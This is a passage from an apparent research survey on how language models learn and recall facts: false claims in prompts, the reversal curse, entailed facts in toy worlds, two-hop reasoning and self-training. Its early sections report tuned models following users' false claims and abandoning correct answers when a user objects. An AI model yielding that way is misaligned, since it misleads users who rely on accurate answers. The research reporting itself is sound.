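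Pretrained models generally followed false claims at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions, but the tuned Qwen3 8B followed them 18.1% more than its pretrained version. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models followed false claims less often, but the tuned Qwen3 models followed them often at every size.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that tuning makes models agree with users more. Part of the explanation may be that, on matters of opinion, models have no firmly memorized answer to compete with the user's. Yao and colleagues also found that tuned models initially favor their own answer by a much larger margin, so a claim that shifts the odds by the same amount changes the answer less often. This larger margin would fit Du and colleagues' result for tuning but not their result for size, because Yao and colleagues found that larger pretrained models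 held their answers only slightly more firmly.

Models can also prefer one source to another when they have encountered neither before. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 instruction-tuned models two conflicting claims about fictional people, places and things, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

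### Different speakers or one incoherent model

Dragonevskiy accepted the objection that a model is not irrational if it accurately predicts different writers. The same objection applies to the toy networks, whose two predictions about Churchill conflict only if we read both as the network's own view. Lampinen and colleagues likewise interpret their results as role-play rather than changes of belief.

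The objection is less convincing for real models answering real users. Dragonevskiy's point about the style of a user's question also applies to false claims in the question, because a user's mistake is no reason for the model's reply to be wrong. Some of the effects also have little to do with who is speaking. In Yao and colleagues' tests, just mentioning an option had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement, and it is hard to see why talking as if to a child should mark a source as reliable.

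How to get one answer from the model depends on which reading is right. If the model is predicting speakers, it has no single answer until the speaker is determined, so the user needs to specify a reliable speaker. In the toy case with $\rho=0.8$, putting a true statement before the question raises the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to almost 1.

Further training can also make a reliable speaker the default. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on truthful answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. Its share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, while training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement. This suggests that the training changed which speaker the model imitated more than what it knew. But on a separate set of misconceptions, its score rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin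 of error. Joshi and colleagues also note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA.

A model may not keep its default speaker throughout a conversation, as the chakra conversation showed. Tuning can also make its answers more likely to change when a user objects. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. The tuned versions gave up correct answers more often, including some they had held firmly.

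If the dependence on context is instead a form of incoherence, specifying a speaker only hides the problem. The user needs a model that gives the same answer after any irrelevant introduction, and next-token training on text like Ravfogel and colleagues' penalizes such a model by up to $H_2(\rho)$ per answer. The user would have to change the training objective or find a rule for combining the model's answers from many contexts. Weighting each context by how common it is would give the right answer a probability of about 0.8 in the toy case, but on a topic where most sources repeat the same misconception, it would favor the misconception.

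## Facts trained in one direction and asked in the other

In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy texts, a model contradicted itself because both contexts occurred in training and called for different predictions. A contradiction can also persist because only one of the two contexts occurs in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" could often answer questions that gave A and asked for B, but not questions that gave B and asked for A. If the training text never puts B first, failing to answer the reversed question does not raise the training loss.

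### The 2023 experiments

Berglund and colleagues wrote facts about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 base models on them. The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts, and always after it in a second set. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A third set included each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such sentences are reversible.

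When the description came first in training, the largest model (175 billion parameters) gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for 0.1% of names. When the name came first, it gave the right description for 50.0% of names but the right name for none of the descriptions.

Berglund and colleagues compared the log probabilities that models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, assigned to the correct name and to a randomly chosen wrong one. None of the 12 training runs showed a statistically significant difference, and the correct name was slightly less probable in 11 of them. Larger models did no better than small ones, and training on 40,000 examples instead of about 3,000 did not help either.

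"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people. The model correctly named the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Meta's Llama-1 models, which had only been pretrained, showed the same pattern, which suggests that the gap does not come only from tuning GPT-4 to withhold facts about private people.

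The models could infer "B is A" from "A is B". GPT-4 had no trouble answering the reversed question when the prompt contained "A is B". The difficulty arises only when the fact has to come from the weights.

### Recent models

The gap is much smaller in recent models tested on better-known facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, wrote questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asked for whatever the article mentioned second, and a reverse question asked for what it mentioned first. They considered only facts that a model could complete when given the original passage. Without reasoning before it answered, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Reasoning first cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models had lower recall on reverse questions, and the exception was Gemini 2.5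 Flash.

On multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models. But in *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) found a small gap when they asked 18 open models multiple-choice questions about 1,272 facts in both directions. The gap ranged from 7.2 points in favor of the direct question to 6.9 points in favor of the reverse. It clearly favored the direct question in 12 models and the reverse in one. The most accurate model, Qwen3.6-27B, had a gap of 0.9 points, within the margin of error.

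These results don't show that models have learned to reverse facts, because nobody controlled the models' training data, and a large corpus may well contain a fact from Wikipedia in both orders. More obscure facts remain difficult. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) found that four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters rarely named a correct child when asked to complete a sentence such as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's child is".

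### Why learning one direction leaves the other unchanged

Suppose the training text contains "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The loss on the mother's name depends on the probability the model gives it after "Tom Cruise's mother is", and the update raises that probability. The model also had to predict "Tom Cruise", but from the text before the sentence, not from his mother's name. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about the mother to the network's representation of the son. Adding information about the son to the representation of the mother would also make sense, but the gradient doesn't depend on predictions the model may need to make later.

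Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove a version of this for a very simple network. Each token has a fixed vector of $d$ numbers, and the network has one trainable matrix $\Theta$. The logit for token $y$ after token $x$ is

$$\ell(y\mid x)=x^{\top}\Theta\,y.$$

If every vector has a single 1, in position $i$ for $x$ and position $j$ for $y$, this logit is the entry $\Theta_{ij}$. The logit for $x$ after $y$ is a different entry, $\Theta_{ji}$. Training on "$x$ then $y$" raises $\Theta_{ij}$ and lowers the other entries in row $i$, but does not change row $j$. The matrix therefore becomes asymmetric, with a strong link from $x$ to $y$ and none from $y$ to $x$.

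The theorem itself uses random vectors, which overlap slightly, so some of the update reaches the reversed logit. But the typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$, so the effect shrinks as $d$ grows. In the earlier formula for how training on one prompt shifts another, this small overlap corresponds to a similarity close to zero.

In their set-up, the training data contains every pair but one in both orders, so the network has many examples of reversal. The remaining pair appears only as "$x_1$ then $y_1$". Let $L_t$ be the training loss at time $t$ and $L^{\text{rev}}_t$ the loss on predicting $x_1$ after $y_1$. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, if $d$ is large enough, then with high probability

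$$\frac{L^{\text{rev}}_t}{L^{\text{rev}}_0}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{L_t}{L_0}\right)^{\epsilon}\quad\text{throughout training.}$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, for example, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value would leave the reversed loss at 93% or more of its starting value. By a second theorem, when the training loss first falls below a chosen level, however low, the reversed answer can still have a probability of less than $2/m$, where $m$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A random guess has a probability of $1/m$.

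Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer whose weights start at zero. They also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 reversals missing from training.

So a model with very low training loss can either fail completely on the reversed question or answer it correctly, and a small change to the training text may be enough to make it succeed. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about how Alice is related to anyone. A model with 1 billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the extra sentences.

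Their proof for a one-layer transformer relies on gradient descent tending toward a weight matrix that fits the training data and has a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This sum is small when the rows are variations on a few patterns. A simplified example of our own, with a single pair, shows how this can produce the reversed link. Let a two-by-two matrix hold the strengths of the links A→A, A→B, B→A and B→B. If the training text only requires A→B to be 1, the norm is smallest, at 1, when all the other links are zero. If the identity sentences also require A→A and B→B to be 1, the norm is 2.24 with B→A at zero but only 2 with B→A at 1, so the matrix with the smallest norm now includes the reversed link.

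The proof assumes that the network already represents a relation and its inverse, such as "husband" and "wife", as exact opposites. The practical result may also be fragile. When Seo and Lim tried identity sentences on parent–child facts with an 8-billion-parameter model, it named a correct child only 1.3% of the time.

### Why the failure breaks no law of probability over texts

A left-to-right model's probabilities over texts are always coherent, by the counting argument. But "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" are different texts, and the laws of probability link their probabilities only if we read both as claims about the same family.

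As with the word before "cats", we can recover the name from the model's forward predictions. We put each candidate name into the gap in "___'s mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and compare how probable the model finds the rest of the sentence. A model that has learned the forward sentence will favor Tom Cruise, even if it answers the prompt "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" incorrectly.

Seo and Lim did this kind of calculation for real models, and so measured how far the two directions disagree. If a model's answers in both directions came from one distribution over families, Bayes' theorem would require

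$$\frac{P(\text{child}\mid\text{parent})}{P(\text{child})}=\frac{P(\text{parent}\mid\text{child})}{P(\text{parent})}.$$

For a given parent, $P(\text{parent})$ is the same for every candidate, so ranking candidates by how probable they make the parent's name should give the same order as ranking them by how probable their names are after the parent's, corrected for how common each candidate's name is.

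The two directions produced different rankings. Seo and Lim took 512 parents and gave the models a list of 64 names for each, including a correct child. Averaging the scores of four models, they picked the right child for 87.9% of parents by scoring "[child]'s parent is" and for 73.4% by scoring "[parent]'s child is" with the correction. When the wrong names resembled the right one, the figures fell to 71.3% and 55.9%. The models are therefore incoherent over propositions, even though their probabilities over strings are perfectly coherent.

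It also suggests another reading of the multiple-choice results. Knowing the forward direction could be enough to pick out the right answer when it is among the options. Reasoning before answering might help in a similar way, if the model thinks of candidates and checks them in the direction it knows. Calderon and colleagues did not test this explanation. They conclude from the multiple-choice results that models know the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one, and they think reasoning mainly helps the model retrieve what it has stored.

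### When the loss does register the failure

The failure raises the loss when the reversed wording occurs in the corpus. In most of the runs by Berglund and colleagues, the correct name had a log probability of around −10 or −11 after its description. If a document gave the description first, the loss on the name would therefore be about 10.5 nats, and a model that had made the inference could avoid most of it. But as with the rare prompt in Case 3, a single such document would barely change the average loss.

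Some occurrences of the reversed order would not help much. A document may say that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space and begin the next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". The model can predict the second mention of the name by copying the first, so the loss there is already low and the update does little to store the reversed fact in the weights.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that more text will not solve the problem, because a few facts account for a large share of mentions while many others appear rarely or only once. A fact that appears once appears in only one direction. Even a famous person can have an obscure parent, whom writers mention mainly in articles about the child.

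Another result from Seo and Lim fits this explanation. When the child was the notable person, the models were more accurate with sentences that began with the child. On 1,024 facts with a notable parent and a less well-known child, they were more accurate with sentences that began with the parent. The two sets of facts also differed in other ways, such as when the people lived, so notability may not be the whole cause.

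The gap largely disappears when the training text contains both wordings. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports nearly identical accuracy in the two directions in a controlled experiment with such text.

### Reverse training

Golovneva and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary text by training on every document twice, once as written and once backward. The loss function stays the same, but contexts in which B comes before A now contribute to the loss. Reversing every word would turn "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so one version keeps names intact and turns "Tom Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Tom Cruise". Another version cuts the text into random segments and reverses their order.

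They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further on fictional facts like those in the 2023 experiments. For facts whose name had come first, the model never produced the right name from the description after ordinary training. Reversing the text while keeping names intact raised accuracy to 89.7%, and reversing the order of random segments raised it to 99.0%. Producing a description from a name was harder. Accuracy was 4.0% with ordinary training, 6.0% with names kept intact and 70.0% with random segments, presumably because only the random segments were long enough to keep a whole description in its normal order.

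The gains in pretraining were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them about celebrities and their parents. They compared reverse training with standard training on either 2 trillion tokens, which takes as much computation, or 1 trillion, which uses as much text. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer among those sampled, and the average score on nine standard benchmarks.

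| Pretraining | Parent from celebrity, 10 samples | Celebrity from parent, 1 sample | Celebrity from parent, 10 samples | Standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2 trillion tokens | 3.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 47.5 |
| Reversed, some names intact | 3.8 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 47.6 |
| Reversed, random segments | 4.5 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 48.8 |

To save computation, the third model's reversed text kept names intact in only 5% of the data. Reverse training roughly quadrupled accuracy on the harder question with one sample, but only to 3.6%. It also lowered benchmark scores by up to about 2 points compared with standard training on twice as much text. Golovneva and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to small models, limited pretraining and a lack of further tuning.

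What the models learned depended closely on how the text was reversed. In an experiment with 100,000 invented biographies, a model trained on reversed text that kept names intact could give a person's full name from six biographical details 99.0% of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. A model trained on text reversed word by word gave the last name 99.3% of the time and the full name 0.0% of the time. No version of the method enabled a model to name a person from a birth date alone. The biographies began with the name, so in the reversed text the name came after all the other details, and the model had learned to predict it only from those details together.

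### One shared fact or two stored ones

Masked training gives a model backward predictions without rewriting the text. If the training text says "A is B", the model sometimes has to fill in "___ is B". This still differs from the reversed question "B is ___", because the known word is now on the other side of the blank. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how learning can carry over in a one-layer model. The support that word B gives to answer A is

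$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B},$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is a stored strength that doesn't depend on word order and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that the blank at position $i$ pays to B at position $j$. Filling in "___ is B" increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the reversed question uses the same quantity. The reversed question benefits only if the blank also attends to B when B comes first, which Jeon and colleagues support with a proof under idealized assumptions and with experiments.

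In that model, one stored number is used for both word orders. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for similar sharing in trained networks and found little sign of it. They compared ordinary next-token training with masked training and with a method in which a left-to-right model reads a masked version of a sentence and then predicts the full one. Most of the facts appeared in both directions in training, but the test facts appeared in only one.

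Ordinary training scored close to zero on the reversed test questions. On the 2023 fictional-celebrity facts, masked training reached 86.4% with BERT-Large, and the left-to-right version reached 45.0% with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so the two results differ in model as well as objective. But when the masks never covered A, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets that allowed this check, so the models learned to answer with A only if training sometimes required them to predict it.

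Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the networks' internal states just before they answered the forward and reversed questions. If both answers came from one shared fact, these states should be more alike than the states for two unrelated facts. The forward and reversed states were far apart, and in the masked model the reversed fact looked much like an unrelated one. They also trained a linear probe to recognize the difference between a fact's forward and reversed states. In the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't distinguish this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. In the masked model, the probe mostly confused it with the difference between two facts about the same subject.

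They conclude that the networks probably store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Some distance between the states is expected, since one has to produce B and the other A, and a linear probe would miss a nonlinear connection. The distance measurements also covered only 20 facts.

Seo and Lim provide some further support. Their masked model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the forward facts without any reversed examples, named a correct child only 1.8% of the time. When they added the reversed pairs to the training data, with labels that were 91.5% correct, it answered 84.3% of the questions correctly. Masking alone may have worked for Coda-Forno and colleagues because their models had seen many other facts in both directions.

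A model that stores the two directions of a fact separately can answer both questions correctly and still become inconsistent when one direction changes. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers edited a fact inside a network and the edit did not carry over to the reverse direction.

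## Facts never stated but fixed by a general rule

The reversal curse concerns a single rule, that if A is B's parent, then B is A's child. Other rules also let a few stated facts determine many unstated ones. For example, a parent's parent is a grandparent, and a step to the left undoes a step to the right. An entailed fact is one that the training text doesn't state but that follows from stated facts and such a rule. A model that knows the stated facts but gets an entailed one wrong contradicts itself. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) tests whether networks learn entailed facts, using artificial worlds where every entailed fact can be worked out in advance.

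### Worlds of states and actions

In these worlds, every action taken in any state leads to some state. One such world has four positions in a circle, numbered 0 to 3, where "right" adds one to the position and "left" subtracts one. The training data might include the step left from 2 to 1 but not the step right from 1 to 2. If left and right always undo each other, the missing step must lead to 2. In general, the seen steps and the rule entail a missing step if it leads to the same state in every world that fits them.

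Most of Detkov and Thomson's worlds had 1,024 states, and the actions were random except that they obeyed the rule. In the left–right world, "left" shuffled the states and "right" reversed the shuffle, so a state's number gave no clue to its neighbors. The networks were never given the rule. They trained on 95% of the steps and were tested on the other 5%, all of which followed from the rule and the training steps.

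As with reversed questions, a network can get a held-out step right or wrong at the same training loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues showed something similar in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024). They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the letters occur equally often, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training text, but a model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's.

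The transformer did so for 43.7% of such prompts. Two other models, trained with extra helpful or misleading examples, reached the same minimal test loss but obeyed the rule at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports a related result, that larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

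### Showing or hiding the intermediate state

A training path through the circle might be "0, right, 1, right, 2". In what Detkov and Thomson call next-state training, the network predicts the 1 from "0, right" and the 2 from "0, right, 1, right". In compositional training, it predicts the 1 from the same input, but the 2 from "0, right, right". The two kinds of training use the same paths and target states and differ only in the input.

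The table shows whether networks learned the entailed steps under each kind of rule.

| Rule | Example | Intermediate state shown | Intermediate state hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Right undoes left | No | Yes |
| Commutative | Forward then right ends where right then forward does | No | Yes |
| Composition | A parent's parent is a grandparent | No | Yes |
| Periodic | Four quarter turns return to the start | No | No |
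| Copy | Two actions always have the same result | Yes | Yes |

When the intermediate state was shown, transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models all fitted the steps in the training data but did no better than chance on the entailed ones, except in the trivial copy world. On average, 64% of their wrong answers matched the result of taking a different action from the same state. In the circle, for example, a network trained on an example where moving left from 1 leads to 0 might predict that moving right from 1 also leads to 0. The training data contradicted this pattern at almost every state.

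Larger models did not help. Detkov and Thomson increased a transformer from 0.33 million to 5.6 million parameters, the world from 1,024 to 8,192 states, and training to as many as 300,000 training steps. Every version got 100% of the seen steps right and at most 0.4% of the entailed ones. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

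When the intermediate state was hidden, accuracy on entailed steps averaged 96% for the inverse, commutative and composition rules. In the largest inverse world, the same transformer's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 97%.

This is probably because a network given the intermediate state can predict each step from the latest state and action alone, so it can reach the lowest loss by memorizing every step separately. Without the intermediate state, it has to compute that state and then apply the next action to it. Its training data also includes many inputs like "3, left, right" whose answer is the starting state, so learning that right undoes left improves its predictions. Errors on entailed steps still don't affect the loss, so hiding the state only changes how the network generalizes.

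Even in the format that works, a model that has learned the seen steps may not have learned the entailed ones. In the inverse world, transformers learned all the seen steps within 1,200 training steps but took 16,000 to get half the entailed ones right. In a composition world, accuracy also rose with the number of instances of the rule in the training data, from 2% with 31 instances to 24% with 256 and 93% with 922.

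The failure on periodic rules is harder to explain. Detkov and Thomson tried loops of three, four and five steps, with training paths of up to eight steps. Accuracy stayed at chance even though many of the paths were long enough to go all the way around the loop.

A similar contrast appears in models that predict what an agent will see as it moves through a simulated 3D environment. Accuracy on entailed steps was 83% for the inverse rule and 93% for the commutative rule when the intermediate images were hidden, but 50% and 51% when they were shown. The latter figures are little better than the 41% and 44% from simply shifting the pixels.

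### The same facts in two wordings

Detkov and Thomson then fine-tuned pretrained-only language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on Wikidata facts about 512 people whom they had renamed. They used ordinary next-token loss throughout and changed only the wording. One version of the text named the intermediate person, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included sentences that each stated a single fact.

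When the text named the intermediate person, the models got about 1% of the entailed facts right, barely better than guessing. When it didn't, they got 45% right for the inverse rule (predecessor and successor) and 73% for the composition rule (parent and grandparent). So even with the same facts and the same loss function, results can vary greatly with how the sentences are written.

The grandparent result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has read "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" only needs to learn that "grandparent" means "parent's parent". Detkov and Thomson tested how much this shortcut matters in an artificial world by removing the paths that revealed the held-out answers. This lowered accuracy from 92% to 50% when intermediate states were hidden. When the states were shown, accuracy was zero with or without those paths.

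Neither wording helped with parent and child, the relation in the reversal curse. A parent can have more than one child, so the rule leaves several possible answers. In artificial family trees where every parent had one child, a transformer trained with hidden intermediate states reached 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, and to 3% or less when the chance was 75% or more. Parents in the Wikidata set had 2.5 children on average.

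### Consequences that depend on other consequences

Some entailed facts follow only from other entailed facts. Suppose that going forward from 1 leads to 0, going right from 0 leads to 2, and going right from 1 leads to 3. If the order of the two actions doesn't matter, going forward from 3 must lead to 2. Inferring this takes one round if the training data contains all three steps, and at least two if the network must first infer one of them.

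Accuracy fell steeply with the number of rounds. A transformer trained on two-action paths with hidden states got 95% of one-round steps right, 49% of two-round steps, 15% of three-round steps and 5% of four-round steps. On steps with more rounds, it did no better than chance. Training on three-action paths raised two-round accuracy by 43 percentage points. Training on four-action paths also improved accuracy on the deeper steps, but accuracy on the deepest ones leveled off at about 20%.

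The networks seem to build on their own earlier inferences. Across training, only 3% of their correct inferences came before they had learned the other missing steps those inferences required. The figure was 11% in a comparison that kept the timing but scrambled which steps depended on which. With four-action paths, each extra round up to the fourth took about twice as long to learn.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found a similar obstacle in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained GPT-2-style models to chain two, three or four facts without writing out the steps, and the training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of facts in the chain.

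### Two-step questions

Large language models also have difficulty chaining facts without writing out the steps. If the training text states that Dana's mother is Ruth and that Ruth was born in Oslo, it entails that Dana's mother was born in Oslo. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o on fictional facts. They report in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that the models recalled the individual facts perfectly but answered two-step questions at chance level unless they wrote out their reasoning. The models did succeed without written reasoning when the two facts appeared together in training or in the prompt.

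Models do better with real facts. The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* found that, when answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions but at most 12% of questions with four or more steps, although they knew all the facts needed. When the prompt included the facts, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. Some of the correct answers from memory may not involve inference, because the answer to a two-step question can appear directly in pretraining text.

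In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied how the next-token loss itself affects this skill. They invented two separate groups of 500 entities and wrote ten single facts about each entity, such as "a's mother is b". They also wrote 10,000 two-step sentences about the first group only, such as "a's mother's birthplace is c". They then tested whether a model could answer two-step questions about the second group, whose single facts it had learned.

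Because they generated the text themselves, they could split the loss exactly:

$$L(\theta)=H_{\text{train}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{train}}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\bigr)}_{R}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{train}}}\ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{q_\theta(y\mid x)}}_{\Delta(\theta)}.$$

Here $H_{\text{train}}$ is the entropy of the training text, $p_{\text{train}}$ gives its next-token frequencies, and $q_\theta$ gives the model's predictions. The reference $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the best predictor that encodes the relevant facts but treats all entities alike. Only $\Delta$ depends on the model. It is zero for a model that matches the reference and $-R$ for one that reproduces the training frequencies and so has the lowest possible loss.

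$R$ is therefore what a model gains by memorizing the peculiarities of this training set. It comes to 2.03 nats per two-step sentence, or 0.17 nats per predicted token, compared with an entropy of 0.52. Most of it, 1.37 nats, comes from predicting the question in a sentence. Any of ten relations could follow "a's mother's", but the training set typically contains only about two of them after a given beginning, and a model can memorize which two.

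Another 0.35 nats comes from learning that two-step sentences are never about the second group. The lowest-loss model would therefore assign zero probability to every test question. The answers contribute nothing to $R$ because the facts already determine them.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhang and Chen first tried an eight-layer transformer and two looped transformers, which run the same layers twice. None answered more than 1.2% of the second group's questions correctly at any point, even when the loss scored only the answers. An ordinary transformer has a particular difficulty because it looks up the second fact in later layers than the first and needs a separate copy of the fact there. Single-fact sentences do not force it to store that copy.

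They then designed a looped network called Baton, which passes the intermediate entity to the second run in the same form as an input word, so it can look up the second fact just as it would for a single-fact question. When the loss scored only the answers, the most stable version (Baton-Q₀) reached 99% accuracy on the second group and stayed there. With ordinary next-token loss, its accuracy, averaged over six training runs, rose to 78% and then fell to 49%. Individual runs ended between 14% and 86%.

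To find out why, Zhang and Chen divided the gradient into three parts. The first moves the model toward the reference predictor, the second moves it from there toward the frequencies in the training set, and the third is noise from whichever token a sentence happens to contain. They removed parts of the gradient by replacing the observed token with a set of probabilities wherever the facts and sentence format did not determine the next token.

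| What the model learned to predict | Part of the gradient removed | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual next tokens | None | 78% | 49% |
| The training set's frequencies | Noise | 93% | 73% |
| The reference predictor's probabilities | Noise and the pull toward training frequencies | 93% | 58% |
| The answers only | Everything except the answers | 99% | 99% |

Removing the noise raised the peak and delayed the decline. Removing the pull toward the training frequencies as well brought no further gain, so the reward for memorizing the training set can't be the whole cause of the decline.

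With the reference probabilities, Zhang and Chen traced the decline to a single prediction, the relation that follows the description of the intermediate entity. After "a's mother's", for instance, the model has to predict "birthplace". Dropping that target kept final accuracy at 99%. With the actual next tokens, dropping it raised final accuracy only to 61%. They don't know how this target lowers accuracy, and no single change to the optimizer settings prevented the decline.

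During the decline, the network still answered the first group's two-step questions and recalled the second group's single facts. On the second group's two-step questions, it usually identified the intermediate entity but failed to use it correctly in the second step. A developer who checked only the kinds of question found in the training text would have missed the problem.

These results come from small models and one sentence template. Zhang and Chen cite earlier work in which looped or weight-sharing transformers answered such questions after training on about 7 to 13 two-step sentences per fact. Their own main experiment used two per fact, and the standard designs still failed when they raised this to four.

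The two-step sentences already leave out the intermediate entity, as in the format that worked for Detkov and Thomson. The results may differ because of which entities appeared as hidden intermediates in training. Detkov and Thomson held out steps at random, so most states still appeared as hidden intermediates in other paths, while the entities in Zhang and Chen's second group never appeared in that position.

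### Learning from self-generated text

Betz and Richardson obtained much more coherent models, but not from pretraining alone. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), they simulated 15 authors who each ranked items from a set of 200, as one might rank people by height. Each author was consistent but disagreed with the others. In half of the corpora, authors compared only items less than 50 places apart in their ranking. Many other comparisons never appeared in the text but followed from those that did.

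Betz and Richardson trained small T5 networks from scratch to fill in blanks and continue these texts. They measured a network's belief that one item ranks above another by hiding the relation word and reading off the probability the network assigned to that word.

After pretraining, the networks' beliefs were incoherent. For example, they changed with the order of the preceding sentences, and some networks failed more than 15% of the transitivity tests. These tests check whether a network that believes that Ann is taller than Bo and that Bo is taller than Cy also gives enough credence to Ann being taller than Cy.

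An earlier study with the same kind of corpus, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (2022), traces much of this to disagreement between authors. Suppose three authors rank three people from tallest to shortest as Ann, Bo, Cy; Bo, Cy, Ann; and Cy, Ann, Bo. Two of the three put Ann above Bo, two put Bo above Cy and two put Cy above Ann. A network that learns these proportions separately ends up with circular majority rankings, even though every author is consistent. Across 120 networks, violations were more frequent where the authors' combined judgments contained more violations (correlation 0.54).

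A network can fail this test without violating the laws of probability. For example, someone who thought the three rankings equally likely would give each of the three comparisons a probability of two-thirds. Failing the test may also minimize the loss, because the network is accurately predicting a mixture of authors. Beliefs that change with the order in which a text presents the same facts are a clearer failure.

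Self-training made the networks more coherent. At each step, a network generated a text that continued from sentences to which it assigned high probability. The procedure then split the text into single sentences, hid the relation word in each and trained the network to fill it in. In the 2022 study, this reduced transitivity violations from about 15% to less than 4% in one group of networks. Further training on the original corpus brought no comparable improvement, which is direct evidence that more of the same text would not have been enough.

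With self-training, networks also accepted a new fact that contradicted what they had learned, and they adjusted related beliefs while remaining about as coherent as before. Networks trained only on the new fact accepted it too, but their other beliefs became much less coherent. Even with self-training, the adjustments only roughly followed the rules for updating probabilities, and they varied widely between runs.

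### What could explain the contrast

Self-training is probably the most important difference. When a network draws a conclusion from premises in its context and then trains on the conclusion without the premises, an entailed fact becomes a training target. The fact then counts in the loss, but so would a wrong conclusion. Detkov and Thomson's networks got no such targets for the held-out steps.

The corpus may have helped too. Betz and Richardson's corpus contained arguments in which a comparison often followed from the two before it. These arguments came from authors who disagreed with one another, so a network couldn't predict every comparison from memory, and using the premises could improve its predictions. In Detkov and Thomson's worlds, each step had one fixed result, so a network could predict it from memory whenever the intermediate state was visible.

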